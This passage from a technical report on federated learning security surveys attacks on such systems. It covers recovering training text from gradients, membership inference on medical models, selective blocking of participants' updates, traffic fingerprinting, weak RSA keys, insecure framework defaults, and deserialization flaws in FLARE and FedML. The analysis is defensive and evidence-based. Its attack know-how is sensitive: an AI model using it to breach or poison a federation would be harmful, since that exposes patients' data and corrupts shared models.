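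Shrikanth and colleagues also tested several defences in the reference setting. Adding noise to the gradient reduced exact recovery to zero at every level they tested. Clipping had no effect, and the attacker still recovered 100 texts. This is unsurprising, because clipping multiplies a gradient by a single factor, and the third step of the attack calculates the scale of each sentence anyway. Noise may not remain effective against newer attacks. DAGER also failed at every noise level, but TIGER then recovered most of the text from the same noisy gradients when the batch was small. Nobody has yet shown that a participant could do the same with an average of several participants' updates.

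Local training protected images in Guo and colleagues' tests, but it made no difference to text recovery here. Recovery was the same in 20 FedAvg set-ups with different learning rates and numbers of local steps. If the steps are small, the weights barely change between them, so several steps on the same texts produce almost the same update as one larger step. Larger steps, or many passes over different batches, might protect the texts better.

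The attack failed completely when the server passed the average through the Adam optimiser. In the first round, Adam removes nearly all information about the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and leaves mainly their signs. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for Adam might still succeed.

### Who was in the training data

The usual attack on a finished model is membership inference. Its average success can be misleading, because an attacker who identifies a few people with near certainty may do more harm than one who does slightly better than chance on everyone. Researchers therefore often fix a low rate of false alarms, such as 0.1% of non-members, and report how many members the attacker finds.

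Tobaben and colleagues measured how an attacker's success at identifying training records depends on dataset size. They took a large image-recognition network already trained on other photos and trained only its last layer on a new dataset. The attacker trained 256 similar models, about half of them with the target record and half without it, and checked which group the real model's output resembled more. With lymph-node tissue images and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker identified 3.2% of the training images when there were 256 per class, but only 0.2% when there were 32,768.

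The difference matters to the people identified, although neither figure seems high. If half of the candidates are members, the attacker's identifications are correct 97% of the time with 256 images per class and 67% of the time with 32,768. With the larger dataset, a person identified as a member could plausibly deny it.

The theory predicts that the attacker's advantage falls tenfold with a hundred times as many records per class. The experiments roughly confirmed this for typical images, but the fall was only about 3.5-fold for the most exposed image. Tobaben and colleagues also estimated how much data would reduce the risk to the level that differential privacy guarantees when its parameter ε is 1 (lower values mean stronger protection). Reducing the average risk to that level at 0.1% false alarms would take 19,000 images per class. Protecting the most exposed image would take 7 million,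 even if the attacker tolerates 10% false alarms. Both figures are extrapolations, and the second goes far beyond the data.

*De-identification is not enough* reports an exception to the pattern in these experiments, where more data means less risk. Its model assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes, and the attacker's advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.43 when the training set shrank from 8,066 notes to 6,050. The model also became slightly less accurate, so it may have learned less from each note. We can't infer much about a clinic with 20 records from a cut of only a quarter, but the result shows that the number of records isn't the only thing that determines the risk.

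In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured how easily individual patients could be identified as members of the training data. They used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and compared the models trained on a given record with those that were not. They scored each patient by their most exposed record, because identifying one record is enough to identify the patient as a member.

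On average, the attacker did little better than chance, but every dataset contained a small group of patients for whom the attack worked very well. Knolle and colleagues call an attack near-perfect if its AUC is at least 0.95, meaning that at least 95% of the time, a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. If the confidence scores of models trained with and without the record follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to finding about half of the members at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 22% at 0.1%. These rates are far above Tobaben and colleagues' averages, though "near-perfect" overstates them.

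Larger models put more patients at risk. In a set of skin images, no image reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest model, but one in ten did with the largest, which also gave better diagnoses. Unusual patients were especially exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often among the most vulnerable records as in the whole dataset, even though the models predicted only breast density. Emergency patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared more than twice as often.

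Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models, achieving AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 with only one other published model for comparison and no graphics processor. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attacker may partly have been recognising the hospital instead of the patient, although a real attacker could exploit the same differences.

Training the models in a federation would not have helped, because these attacks need only the finished model's predictions. It could make matters worse, because every participant in a federation has the model's weights, and the server normally has the updates too. Knolle and colleagues left out attackers who have such access during training, as they consider it unrealistic in a careful deployment.

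Memorisation may harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's past records changes the model's predictions for that patient's future records, including some from after their health had changed. A model that recognises the patient instead of the disease could therefore miss a new illness.

### How well the sceptics' case holds up

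Domingo-Ferrer and other sceptics argue that privacy attacks work mainly on small, overfitted models and require access that real attackers rarely have. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) draws a comparison with poisoning attacks, several of which had looked highly effective but did much less damage under realistic training settings.

The sceptics are largely right about images and an honest-but-curious server. The attacks that need the least access gave poor results, and ordinary choices such as larger batches and several local steps weakened them further. With short texts, however, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most of 128 texts despite local training, with no more access than any participant has. Their attack needs a suitable model and an average without noise, but many federations could meet the second condition by using FedAvg as designed.

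Overfitting explains less than the sceptics suggest. Knolle and colleagues took steps to prevent it, and their models diagnosed new patients almost as well as published ones. Their chest X-ray datasets each contain more than 60,000 patients, so the models weren't trained on tiny samples. The sceptics' claim fits the average patient in these studies quite well, but not the most exposed patients.

The argument about harm is stronger. Domingo-Ferrer's point about plausible denial is weak when the attacker has the patient's own X-ray, which matches nobody else. But such an attacker already knows a lot about the patient, and learning that the X-ray was in a large hospital's training data may add very little. Knolle and colleagues accept that membership may be harmless when a model is trained on a general population. Their more serious example is a model that uses routine blood tests to predict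 whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An attacker who finds that someone's blood results were in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

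## Experiments on the connection between participants and server

An attacker who can't break into the server or a participant's device may still be able to reach the network between them, for example through a hacked router. The attacker may then be able to read, alter or block messages. Standard encryption protects well against reading and altering, but much less against blocking.

### What TLS and mutual authentication prevent

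If a participant uploads its update without encryption, an eavesdropper sees what the server sees and can try the same methods of recovering data from it. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) therefore treats a curious server and an eavesdropper as the same kind of attacker, one who knows the model's structure and how participants train it. The attacker may not need much computing power. In *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning*, Zari, Xu and Neglia (2021) presented an attack for eavesdroppers that used about a thousandth of the memory and a hundred-thousandth of the calculations of existing attacks, and was over four percentage points more accurate on a standard set of small photos.

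Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web pages, prevents this kind of eavesdropping. A modern TLS connection begins roughly as follows:

1. The server sends a certificate, which links its name to a public key. The certificate carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that the participant's device already trusts.
2. The server signs part of the conversation with the matching private key, to prove that the certificate is its own.
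3. Both sides agree on fresh secret keys. They use these to encrypt all later messages and to detect any changes to them.

If an attacker alters an encrypted message, the receiver rejects it. The attacker has then only managed to block the message.

Normally only the server proves its identity. With mutual authentication, the participant also presents a certificate, so an outsider can't send updates in that participant's name. This suits hospitals, which know one another, but is more awkward for phones, because a permanent certificate would let the server recognise the same phone in every round.

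Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume that every connection uses TLS but still list poisoning and the reconstruction of training data as threats. TLS protects an update only on its way to the server, which then decrypts it. It does not check whether the update is poisoned, and anyone who has stolen a clinic's credentials will pass mutual authentication.

### Why altering a download can be worse than reading an upload

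An attacker who can only read the clinic's upload is limited to the update the clinic sends. One who can also alter the download can design the model so that records stay separate in the update. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this exposed images despite large batches and several local steps. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* describes an attacker who takes this approach by modifying the messages sent to participants.

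The clinic may also use the altered model to diagnose its own patients, exposing them to any backdoor in it. The damage may spread to the other hospitals, depending on what the clinic sends back. If it returns its new weights, any change that local training didn't undo goes into the average. With the clinic's share of 0.9%, lowering one weight in its copy by 10 would lower the shared weight by about 0.09. If the clinic returns only the difference between the model it received and the one it trained, the attacker's change cancels out. The difference still comes from training the wrong model, though, so it may push the shared model in a harmful direction.

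With working TLS, an outsider can't do any of this without a stolen or forged key.

### Blocking selected participants

An attacker can block participants' updates without a key. In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who wants the shared model to fail on one class of inputs and work normally otherwise. They suggest that a government might censor a minority language in a word-prediction model this way. The attacker can see who takes part in each round and can block their updates, but can't read them. The attacker also joins the federation as an ordinary participant, and so receives the shared model after every round.

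To decide whom to block, the attacker needs some example inputs from the target class and uses them to test each new version of the model. If the loss on these examples falls, everyone in that round gets equal credit. Suppose A, B and C take part in a round that lowers the loss by 0.3, then B, C and D in one that raises it by 0.1, and then A, D and E in one that lowers it by 0.2. The average credit is 0.25 for A, 0.2 for E, 0.1 for B and C, and 0.05 for D, so the attacker would block A first. More rounds make the ranking more reliable, but they also give the model time to learn the class.

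Severi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 100 participants, and on clothing images and encyclopedia articles with 60. The server picked ten participants per round. In the tests below, only 15 participants had any examples of the target class, which made up at least half of their data. The attacker watched for 30 rounds before blocking anyone. The table gives the final accuracy on the target class with encrypted connections, averaged over four runs.

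| Data | Nobody blocked | 5 chosen | 10 chosen | 15 chosen | 15 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Clothing | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| Digits | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% | 82% |

The attack on the digits was weak largely because the attacker picked out few of the participants who had the target class. After 30 rounds, the attacker's top 15 included fewer than five of these participants for the digits, compared with about ten for the articles and nine for the clothing. Across all the tests with encryption, the model's overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator who checks only that figure would probably miss the attack.

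The study's introduction reports that accuracy on one class of articles fell from 87% to 17% after the attacker blocked five participants. That result is for unencrypted connections, which Severi and colleagues don't expect in practice, but with encryption, accuracy on the same class still fell to 22%. They also report a 43% relative fall in accuracy on one class of clothing when the attacker could observe only 20 of the 60 participants, which would mean a fall from 55% to about 31%. This result also depends on how many of the 20 have examples of that class.

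These results are the main evidence that encryption alone doesn't secure a connection. But the attack relies on participants returning, and the simulated ones each take part about five times in the first 30 rounds, for a federation of 60. Most phones in a large federation take part in a training task only once, so an attacker would gain little from learning which phones were useful in earlier rounds. A network operator could instead block every phone in the region where people speak the targeted language. Hospitals do return every round, but their partners would soon notice if one went missing. A missing phone would raise much less suspicion in a federation where at least 5% of phones are expected to drop out.

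An attacker who also controls some participants can do more damage. When Severi and colleagues added five poisoning participants to the five blocked ones, accuracy on the same class of articles fell from 22% to zero, and clipping alone didn't raise it.

The defence uses the attacker's own method. The server works out which participants help most with the target class and doubles their chance of selection. It usually has an advantage over the attacker because it sees individual updates. On the articles, this raised accuracy under blocking from 22% to 97%. That is higher than the 87% without any attack because the class had been underrepresented to begin with. With clipping added, accuracy reached 95% against blocking and poisoning combined. When the server could see only combined updates, the defence still worked well on these articles but was less effective on some of the other data.

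However, the server has to know which class to protect and have examples of it, and some participants with that class must still be able to reach the server. In the tests on articles and clothing, the attacker blocked only five of these participants, so the server could call on the rest more often. If an attacker cut off everyone with the class, the server would have to recruit new participants, as Severi and colleagues suggest for groups with too little data. Better network routing or monitoring might also help, but a federation's operator often doesn't control the network.

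### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Encryption hides a message's contents, but normally not its approximate size, timing or destination. McMahan and colleagues tested a network with 199,210 weights. If a participant sends each weight as a four-byte number, an update for this network is about 0.8 megabytes. An eavesdropper can therefore estimate the model's size by watching one upload.

In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tried to identify the type of model from packet sizes and timing. They trained convolutional networks on images and recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, on a record of sunspots. Their best classifier correctly labelled all 23 test recordings, but with so few recordings, a classifier with a true accuracy of 88% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.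 The server and the participants ran on a single computer, without a real network between them.

*FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, more realistic experiment, which connected a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook to a server over Wi-Fi and recorded the encrypted traffic at the access point. From recordings of about five minutes, the researchers could tell recurrent networks from convolutional ones with an F1 score above 98%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found.) The score was at most 91% when the traffic could also come from other types of model. The recurrent networks again trained on sequences and the convolutional ones on images, so the classifier may partly have recognised the task. The attack also assumes that devices keep the same Wi-Fi address, but many phones now change theirs.

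Neither experiment recovered any training data. Knowing the type of model could help an outsider choose an attack, but every participant already has the model, and in an open federation the outsider can join to get it. Distinguishing two very different types is also easier than distinguishing modern models from one another. *FLINT* (2026), which tries to identify models from 5G radio signals without access to individual packets, found that coarse traffic statistics were not enough to distinguish modern model families.

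Timing may be more revealing for small participants. Shuvo and colleagues cite earlier work in which training times revealed the size of a dataset. In the hospital example, the clinic takes 10 training steps per round and the university hospital takes 1,000. If their computers are equally fast, someone watching the network can guess which has fewer patients, and therefore whose update would reveal more about each patient.

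Merely taking part can be sensitive too. If an app trains a model on the phones of people with a particular disease, anyone who can link the traffic to a phone learns something about its owner's health. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) addresses this risk in federations without a server. Its attacker controls some of the participants, may be able to watch every link, and uses packet timings and contacts to work out who sent what. As a defence, participants relay each other's messages under several layers of encryption. The paper doesn't cover attackers who drop messages or flood the network.

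### Wireless federations

Anyone within range can receive a radio signal or transmit over it. If the devices use TLS, a nearby eavesdropper learns little more than the size and timing of messages, as on a wired network. Jamming is harder to prevent. Severi and colleagues point out that a jammer has to be close to the victims, which makes it expensive to attack participants spread over a wide area. A hacked router might be harder to obtain than a jammer, but it could block many participants at once.

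Some experimental systems use over-the-air federated learning, in which participants transmit their updates by radio at the same time, as signal strengths, and the signals add up on their way to the receiver. This saves a great deal of transmission time, and because the server receives only the sum, participants get some privacy from it.

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* that the same property makes poisoning harder to stop. If nine participants send +1 and a corrupted one sends −19, the server receives only the sum, −10. It cannot tell whether one participant sent an extreme value or all ten sent −1, so it cannot use the median, the trimmed mean or Krum.

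Ma and colleagues propose a compromise in which each participant calculates a few statistics about its own update, such as its size and direction, and reports them to the server. The server lets trusted participants transmit together, excludes those it considers malicious, and asks suspicious ones for separate updates, which it checks layer by layer. It also keeps a record of each participant's behaviour. In their tests, this greatly reduced the success of backdoors while the model's ordinary accuracy stayed competitive. The first check has a weakness, because a malicious participant could report false statistics. The record of behaviour is of little use for phones that take part only once.

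Over-the-air addition also makes the three powers harder to separate. A jammer's signal becomes part of the sum, so an attempt to block the updates also alters them, and the jammer doesn't need to be a participant. Random noise would only make the sum less accurate, while steering it towards a chosen value would require careful timing and control of the signal's strength. Ordinary encryption doesn't fit this design, because encrypted updates don't add up to anything useful. An eavesdropper next to one phone might therefore receive its signal much more strongly than the others and learn more about its update than the server does.

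### Federations without a server

In a peer-to-peer federation, participants send models or updates directly to their neighbours and combine what they receive. This removes the server, the one machine that could expose everyone's updates. But in the simplest version, each participant's neighbours see the models or updates that only the server would otherwise have seen.

With a server, the university hospital can isolate only the joint contribution of the clinic and the town hospital, from 220 patients. If the clinic sends its update directly, the university hospital gets the contribution of the clinic's 20 patients alone. A thief at the clinic can likewise examine the other two hospitals' updates separately. One weak participant is therefore a much greater danger to the confidentiality of others in a peer-to-peer federation than in one with a server.

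How many others are affected depends on the number of neighbours. Suppose that 20 hospitals each have a 2% risk of being corrupted, independently of the others. If every hospital has four neighbours, the chance that at least one of a given hospital's neighbours is corrupted is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

If each of 20 hospitals sends its updates to the 19 others, and each hospital's machine has a 2% risk of being corrupted, the chance that a given hospital's updates reach at least one corrupted machine is 32%. With a central server that has the same 2% risk, the chance is only 2%, but a corrupted server exposes the updates of all 20 hospitals at once. A peer-to-peer federation therefore makes small leaks more likely and a complete leak less likely.

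This comparison assumes that participants exchange plain updates. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) argues that other methods of training without a server can protect privacy better. It considers participants who follow the protocol but pool what they learn about the others. It also assumes that most messages after the initial set-up are unencrypted, because encrypting every message in a long exchange would add a lot of overhead. An eavesdropper could then read them, so a privacy guarantee for such a system has to cover eavesdroppers as well as neighbours.

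### Old keys on long-lived devices

TLS is only as secure as its keys. Many certificates use RSA, in which the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor the product into those primes can calculate the private key and impersonate its owner.

In September 2026, Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number from a public RSA challenge. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two factors and credits the company's AI, Claude, with helping to find them. It was the second record in 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Earlier that month, McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, thought a government or another organisation with many computers might be able to factor a 1024-bit key, but knew of no one who had. By the usual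 rough formula for the best known method, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one, so Ivezic considers it still out of reach of ordinary computers.

Attackers may be able to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes a technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys and, in some uses, also lowers the estimated security of longer ones. In November, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had reduced the resources needed to forge signatures and to factor keys at that length. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs.

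A long key can also be weak if the program that generated it was faulty. *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (Ryan, 2026) describes hundreds of keys in real use that contained far too many zeros and were quick to factor. Ryan and a colleague traced many of them to old versions of a file-transfer program. Replacing the software doesn't necessarily replace the keys it has already generated.

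None of this work tested a federated system. Up-to-date software normally rejects 1024-bit keys, and McPherrin notes that the web stopped using them more than a decade ago. The danger is greatest for devices still in use after their software support ends, such as hospital scanners or industrial sensors, if they join a federation with their original keys and list of trusted authorities.

An attacker who breaks a scanner's key can pose as that scanner, which amounts to corrupting one participant. An attacker on the network who breaks the server's key can pose as the server to any participant whose traffic passes through the attacker. Breaking a certificate authority's key is more dangerous, because the attacker can then create a certificate in the server's name that every device trusting that authority will accept. McPherrin recovered such a key for fun. It had only 512 bits and belonged to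 a Canadian authority that the Netscape browser trusted in 1999. Netscape removed the authority in 2002, so only a very old device would still accept its certificates.

In modern TLS, these long-term keys prove identity but don't encrypt the messages. An attacker who factors one today can impersonate its owner, but can't use it to decrypt updates recorded last year. Some older versions of TLS used the server's RSA key to protect the secret keys of each connection, so an attacker who factored that key could also decrypt recordings of those connections.

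### Which harms spread

The table assumes a federation with a server and plain averaging.

| What the attacker can do | Harm to the participants on the connection | Harm to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Read one upload | Exposes their update | Little or none |
| Alter one upload | Replaces their contribution | Can corrupt the shared model |
| Alter one download and read the reply | Exposes more of their data and gives them a bad model | May corrupt the shared model |
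| Block selected participants | Removes their contribution | Makes the model worse for similar people elsewhere |
| Pose as the server to everyone | Exposes all updates | Nobody is unaffected |

An attacker who reads the traffic on one connection therefore mostly learns about that participant alone, while one who alters it can corrupt the average that all participants share. An attacker close to the server can read far more, because every participant's traffic passes through the same place. Companies often decrypt TLS traffic on a separate machine in front of the server, and anyone who controls that machine can read and alter all the updates, even if every participant has set up its connection perfectly.

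## What is known from deployed systems

Operators rarely publish how they protect a federation. The software they use is easier to examine, because much of it is open source and public databases list its known flaws.

### Most platforms list no defence against poisoning

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* compares 14 platforms, nine from industry and five from academia. All 14 offer FedAvg, and five list no other way of combining updates. Eleven list no defence against poisoning. The other three, IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower, all offer Krum.

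Privacy techniques are much more common than poisoning defences on the same platforms. All 14 list at least one privacy technique; 12 list differential privacy and seven list secure aggregation. This may be because privacy is the main reason to use federated learning. The researchers say poisoning defences are lacking because they are complex, add computation and, in some cases, need extra infrastructure.

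The comparison may understate the protection available. Differential privacy involves clipping, which also limits untargeted poisoning if the server clips each participant's whole update. Clipping doesn't help if participants are supposed to clip their own updates, because an attacker will skip that step.

The list classes Flower as a simulator, although Flower publishes instructions for running real federations, and it leaves out NVIDIA FLARE, another widely used framework. It also doesn't show which options operators turn on, and a hospital group may use Flower without selecting Krum.

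### Who can connect by default

The defaults for encryption and authentication vary more. NVIDIA FLARE has the strictest of the four frameworks below. According to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, it uses TLS with mutual authentication unless the operator chooses otherwise. Since version 2.5 it has also authenticated every message:

1. The participant logs in with credentials from its "startup kit", a set of files for joining the federation.
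2. The server checks them and issues a token and a signature.
3. The participant attaches both to each later message, and the server checks them every time.

This keeps strangers out, but the thief who stole the clinic's computer also has the startup kit. Operators can also turn off encryption at the server if a secure proxy sits in front of it, but the proxy can then read every update.

Flower's default is an automatic mode, described in *Authenticate SuperNodes*, in which the server accepts any participant that connects. Participants sign their requests, so nobody can impersonate one that has already connected. To restrict access to a list of approved keys, the operator has to start the server with an extra option and register each participant.

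In the automatic mode, an attacker who can reach the server can connect their own computers without hacking a hospital. Suppose ten honest hospitals use Flower this way and combine their updates with the median. An attacker who connects eleven computers has a majority, so the median no longer protects anyone. With plain averaging, one computer is enough. A firewall that admits only the hospitals' addresses would prevent this, but someone has to set it up.

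Flower's server requires encryption unless the operator switches it off, according to Flower's command reference for an earlier version. However, the operator has to supply the certificates, and the basic deployment guide that Flower's *Enable TLS connections* builds on runs with encryption off. Connections between Flower's internal programs are also unencrypted unless the operator configures encryption, so Flower advises keeping them inside a trusted network.

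FATE, a framework from the Chinese bank WeBank, has had weaker defaults. Its older communication program, described in *RollSite*, has TLS off by default for connections to another site. *Eggroll with TLS* explains how to turn it on by editing a settings file and restarting the program. Newer installations may behave differently, since FateFlow's *System Configuration* names another communication program. The same document also lists switches for authenticating clients and sites.

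Open Federated Learning (OpenFL) encrypts all connections by default, according to its *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements*. OpenFL's scripts create a certificate authority just for the federation, and the developers warn that trust in this authority depends on how well the operator guards its private key. Anyone who steals that key can create certificates for any number of false participants or for a false server.

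| Framework | Encryption | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA FLARE | On by default | Holders of a startup kit |
| Flower | On unless switched off, but needs certificates | Anyone who can reach the server, unless the operator registers keys |
| FATE (older communication program) | Off by default between sites | Depends on the settings |
| OpenFL | On by default | Holders of a certificate from the federation's own authority |

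### Flaws that could turn one participant into a server

So far, a corrupted participant could poison the shared model but learn little from it about other participants' data, at least in large rounds. A flaw in the server's software can remove that limit on what the participant learns.

Most of the serious flaws found in federated learning frameworks concern how programs decode messages. To send an update, a program converts it into a string of bytes, from which the receiver rebuilds the original object. Some formats are flexible enough that a malicious message can make the receiver run code the sender chose. Pickle, the usual format in Python, has this weakness.

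The table lists the main published flaws. Severity scores run from 0 to 10, where 7 or above counts as high and 9 or above as critical.

| Framework and year | Flaw | Severity | Versions | Fixed in | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, 2022 | Unsafe decoding | 9.8 | Before 2.1.4 | 2.1.4 | No login |
| vantage6, 2023 | Unsafe decoding | 7.2 | Before 4.0.0 | 4.0.0 | High privileges |
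| FLARE Dashboard, 2026 | Faulty access checks | 9.8 | Before 2.7.2 | 2.7.2 | No login |
| FLARE messages, 2026 | Unsafe decoding | 8.8 | Before 2.7.2 | 2.7.2 | Low privileges |
| FLARE files, 2026 | Unsafe file paths | 6.5 | Before 2.7.2 | 2.7.2 | Low privileges |
| FedML, 2026 | Unsafe decoding | 6.9 | Up to 0.8.9 | No fix listed | No login |

FLARE's history shows how hard this problem is to remove. GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) describes an early case in which FLARE used Pickle to transport its certificate authority's credentials. Version 2.1.2 fixed that. The first flaw in the table, also due to Pickle, came a few weeks later. OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) rates it as critical because an attacker needed only network access to run programs remotely. NVIDIA then replaced Pickle with MessagePack, a safer format, according to the advisory that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

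NVIDIA built its own message system, FOBS, on MessagePack. According to NVIDIA's documentation, FOBS prevents code execution because it decodes only approved types of object. In April 2026, however, NVIDIA disclosed in *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) that a malicious FOBS message might lead to code execution.

This entry in the table matters most for the weakest-link claim. The attacker needed only low privileges, and all exchanges between server and participants use FOBS, so an ordinary participant's login may have been enough to take over the server, although NVIDIA's short description doesn't confirm this. The thief at the clinic could then have read the updates from both other hospitals, unless they used secure aggregation. The thief could also have sent them altered models to extract more information. No robust aggregation rule would have helped, because the attacker would have controlled the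 program that applies it. The other hospitals' computers also decode FOBS messages, so the attacker might have been able to take them over from the server in the same way.

An attacker could exploit the flaw in FLARE's Dashboard without being a participant. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) places the flaw in the part that manages users and authentication, and lists data tampering, information disclosure and code execution among the possible results. Federations that didn't run the Dashboard were presumably safe from it. The third FLARE flaw of that month was less serious, since Tenable's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) mentions only information disclosure. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) confirms that updating to version 2.7.2 fixes all three.

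An attacker can exploit the flaw in FedML's server message handling without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) scores it as medium and rates its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, so the evidence that it allows a complete takeover is weaker than for FLARE. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a high score of 7.3 on an older version of the scale. FedML's developers did not respond to the warning, and Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package* (2026) listed no fixed version in April.

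The flaw in vantage6, another federated learning platform, was less useful to a weak participant. According to Vulners' *OSV:PYSEC-2023-196*, the attacker needed high privileges, which an ordinary hospital account would probably lack. The platform used Pickle by default until version 4.0.0.

These software flaws show that the separation between participants depends on the server's code as well as on the mathematics of averaging. A hospital that has carefully studied gradient inversion may still be more exposed through an old version of FLARE than through that attack. Known flaws can be removed by updating the software, so they do not prove that a federation is permanently only as secure as its weakest member.

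### How many devices attackers already control

Simulations assume that anywhere from 0.01% to 10% of participants are corrupted. Reports of real infections can narrow this range a little, but an attacker who infects a device cannot necessarily alter its updates.

Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year in Review* (2019) found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Google's store. Such apps were about eight times as common on devices that also used other sources. Even the lower figure is eight times the 0.01% share of compromised devices that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for attacks using altered updates. If a server picks 5,000 phones per round and 0.08% are infected, a round includes four infected phones on average, and 98% of rounds include at least one.

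These figures are old and probably overstate the danger to a phone federation. Android keeps apps apart, so a harmful app normally can't change what the keyboard app sends unless the attacker has much deeper control of the phone. Such control must be rarer than infection, but the review doesn't show by how much.

Malware that comes with the device is more worrying, because it can have that deeper control from the start. In July 2025, Google said that the BADBOX 2.0 network included more than ten million infected devices, many of them cheap television boxes. The devices ran a version of Android without Google's security features, so few of them are likely to be in Google's keyboard federation. But if a company trained a model on such television boxes, a large share of its participants could have been infected when they left the factory. Phones have the same problem. Hackread, which published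 Ahmed (2026), *FBI Warns FortiBleed Campaign Still Active, Hits 86,000+ FortiGate Devices*, also reported in October 2026 that malware called Midnight Mimosa came preinstalled on low-cost Android phones.

Ahmed's article concerns equipment that matters more to hospitals, namely FortiGate firewalls, which stand between an organisation's network and the internet. The security company SOCRadar counted more than 86,644 compromised devices in 194 countries. The count alone doesn't give an infection rate, but the rate during this campaign must have been well above 0.01%. At that rate, there would have to be 866 million FortiGates, far more than any maker of business firewalls could plausibly have in use.

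That rate does not apply directly to hospitals in a federation, because many compromised firewalls protect other kinds of organisation, and an attacker who controls one still has to break into the computer that trains the model. If TLS is working, the attacker can normally use the firewall to block updates but not to read or alter them. The firewall is still a good starting point for a further break-in, which the clinic is probably less likely than the university hospital to notice.

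### What cheaper attacks change

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues that attackers are unlikely to corrupt a large share of participants because controlling that many devices costs too much. That argument depends on the cost of attacks, and some attacks are getting cheaper. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop (November 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

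AI lowers only part of the cost of an attack that uses phones. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 per phone, buying enough to make up 0.01% of Gboard's roughly one billion users would cost $2.5 million, with or without AI. But AI could replace many of the engineers the attacker would need, and it could make hacking other people's phones cheaper than buying new ones.

When hacking becomes easier, so does stealing bank logins, so a thief has no new reason to prefer poisoning a keyboard model. The change matters more for an attacker who wants to influence the model itself, such as a government that wants to suppress a language. Bank fraud was never an alternative for that attacker, and easier hacking makes the poisoning easier.

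The cost argument is much weaker for hospitals, because an attacker may need to compromise only one. If cheaper attacks raised each hospital's independent risk from 2% to 4%, the chance of at least one of twenty being compromised would rise from 33% to 56%. The National Cyber Security Centre thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. That is reassuring for a well-run hospital, but the least careful member of a federation is the most likely to neglect such practice.

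### Three real federations

Phones using Google's keyboard, the largest example, now upload encrypted training data to a trusted execution environment instead of sending model updates. A hacked phone can still send invented text, but it has no update to enlarge. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker would then need many more phones to poison the model. However, an attacker who found a flaw in the trusted execution environment could reach many users' data in one place.

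The MELLODDY project joined ten competing pharmaceutical companies that wanted to better predict how molecules behave without revealing their research. Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues (2023), in *MELLODDY*, report that the companies trained on more than 2.6 billion measurements covering over 21 million molecules. Each company shared the lower layers of its network but kept the final layers private, because these make predictions for its own experiments and reveal most directly what it is testing. Secure aggregation hid the individual updates to the shared layers.

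Heyndrickx and colleagues describe the MELLODDY platform as audited for privacy and security, which most federations are not. Such an audit is useful evidence about the platform's design and code at the time, but much weaker evidence about the ten companies' own computers, and it can't guarantee that a company trains on honest data. MELLODDY had to rely on the companies' contracts and reputations for much of that assurance. A company that sabotaged the shared layers would also have harmed its own model.

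In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model to outline brain tumours on scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The average was 89 patients per site, so the small local datasets in this report's hospital example are realistic for rare diseases. The project used OpenFL, which encrypts connections by default. But if each site independently had a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controlled at least one of the 71 would be 76%.

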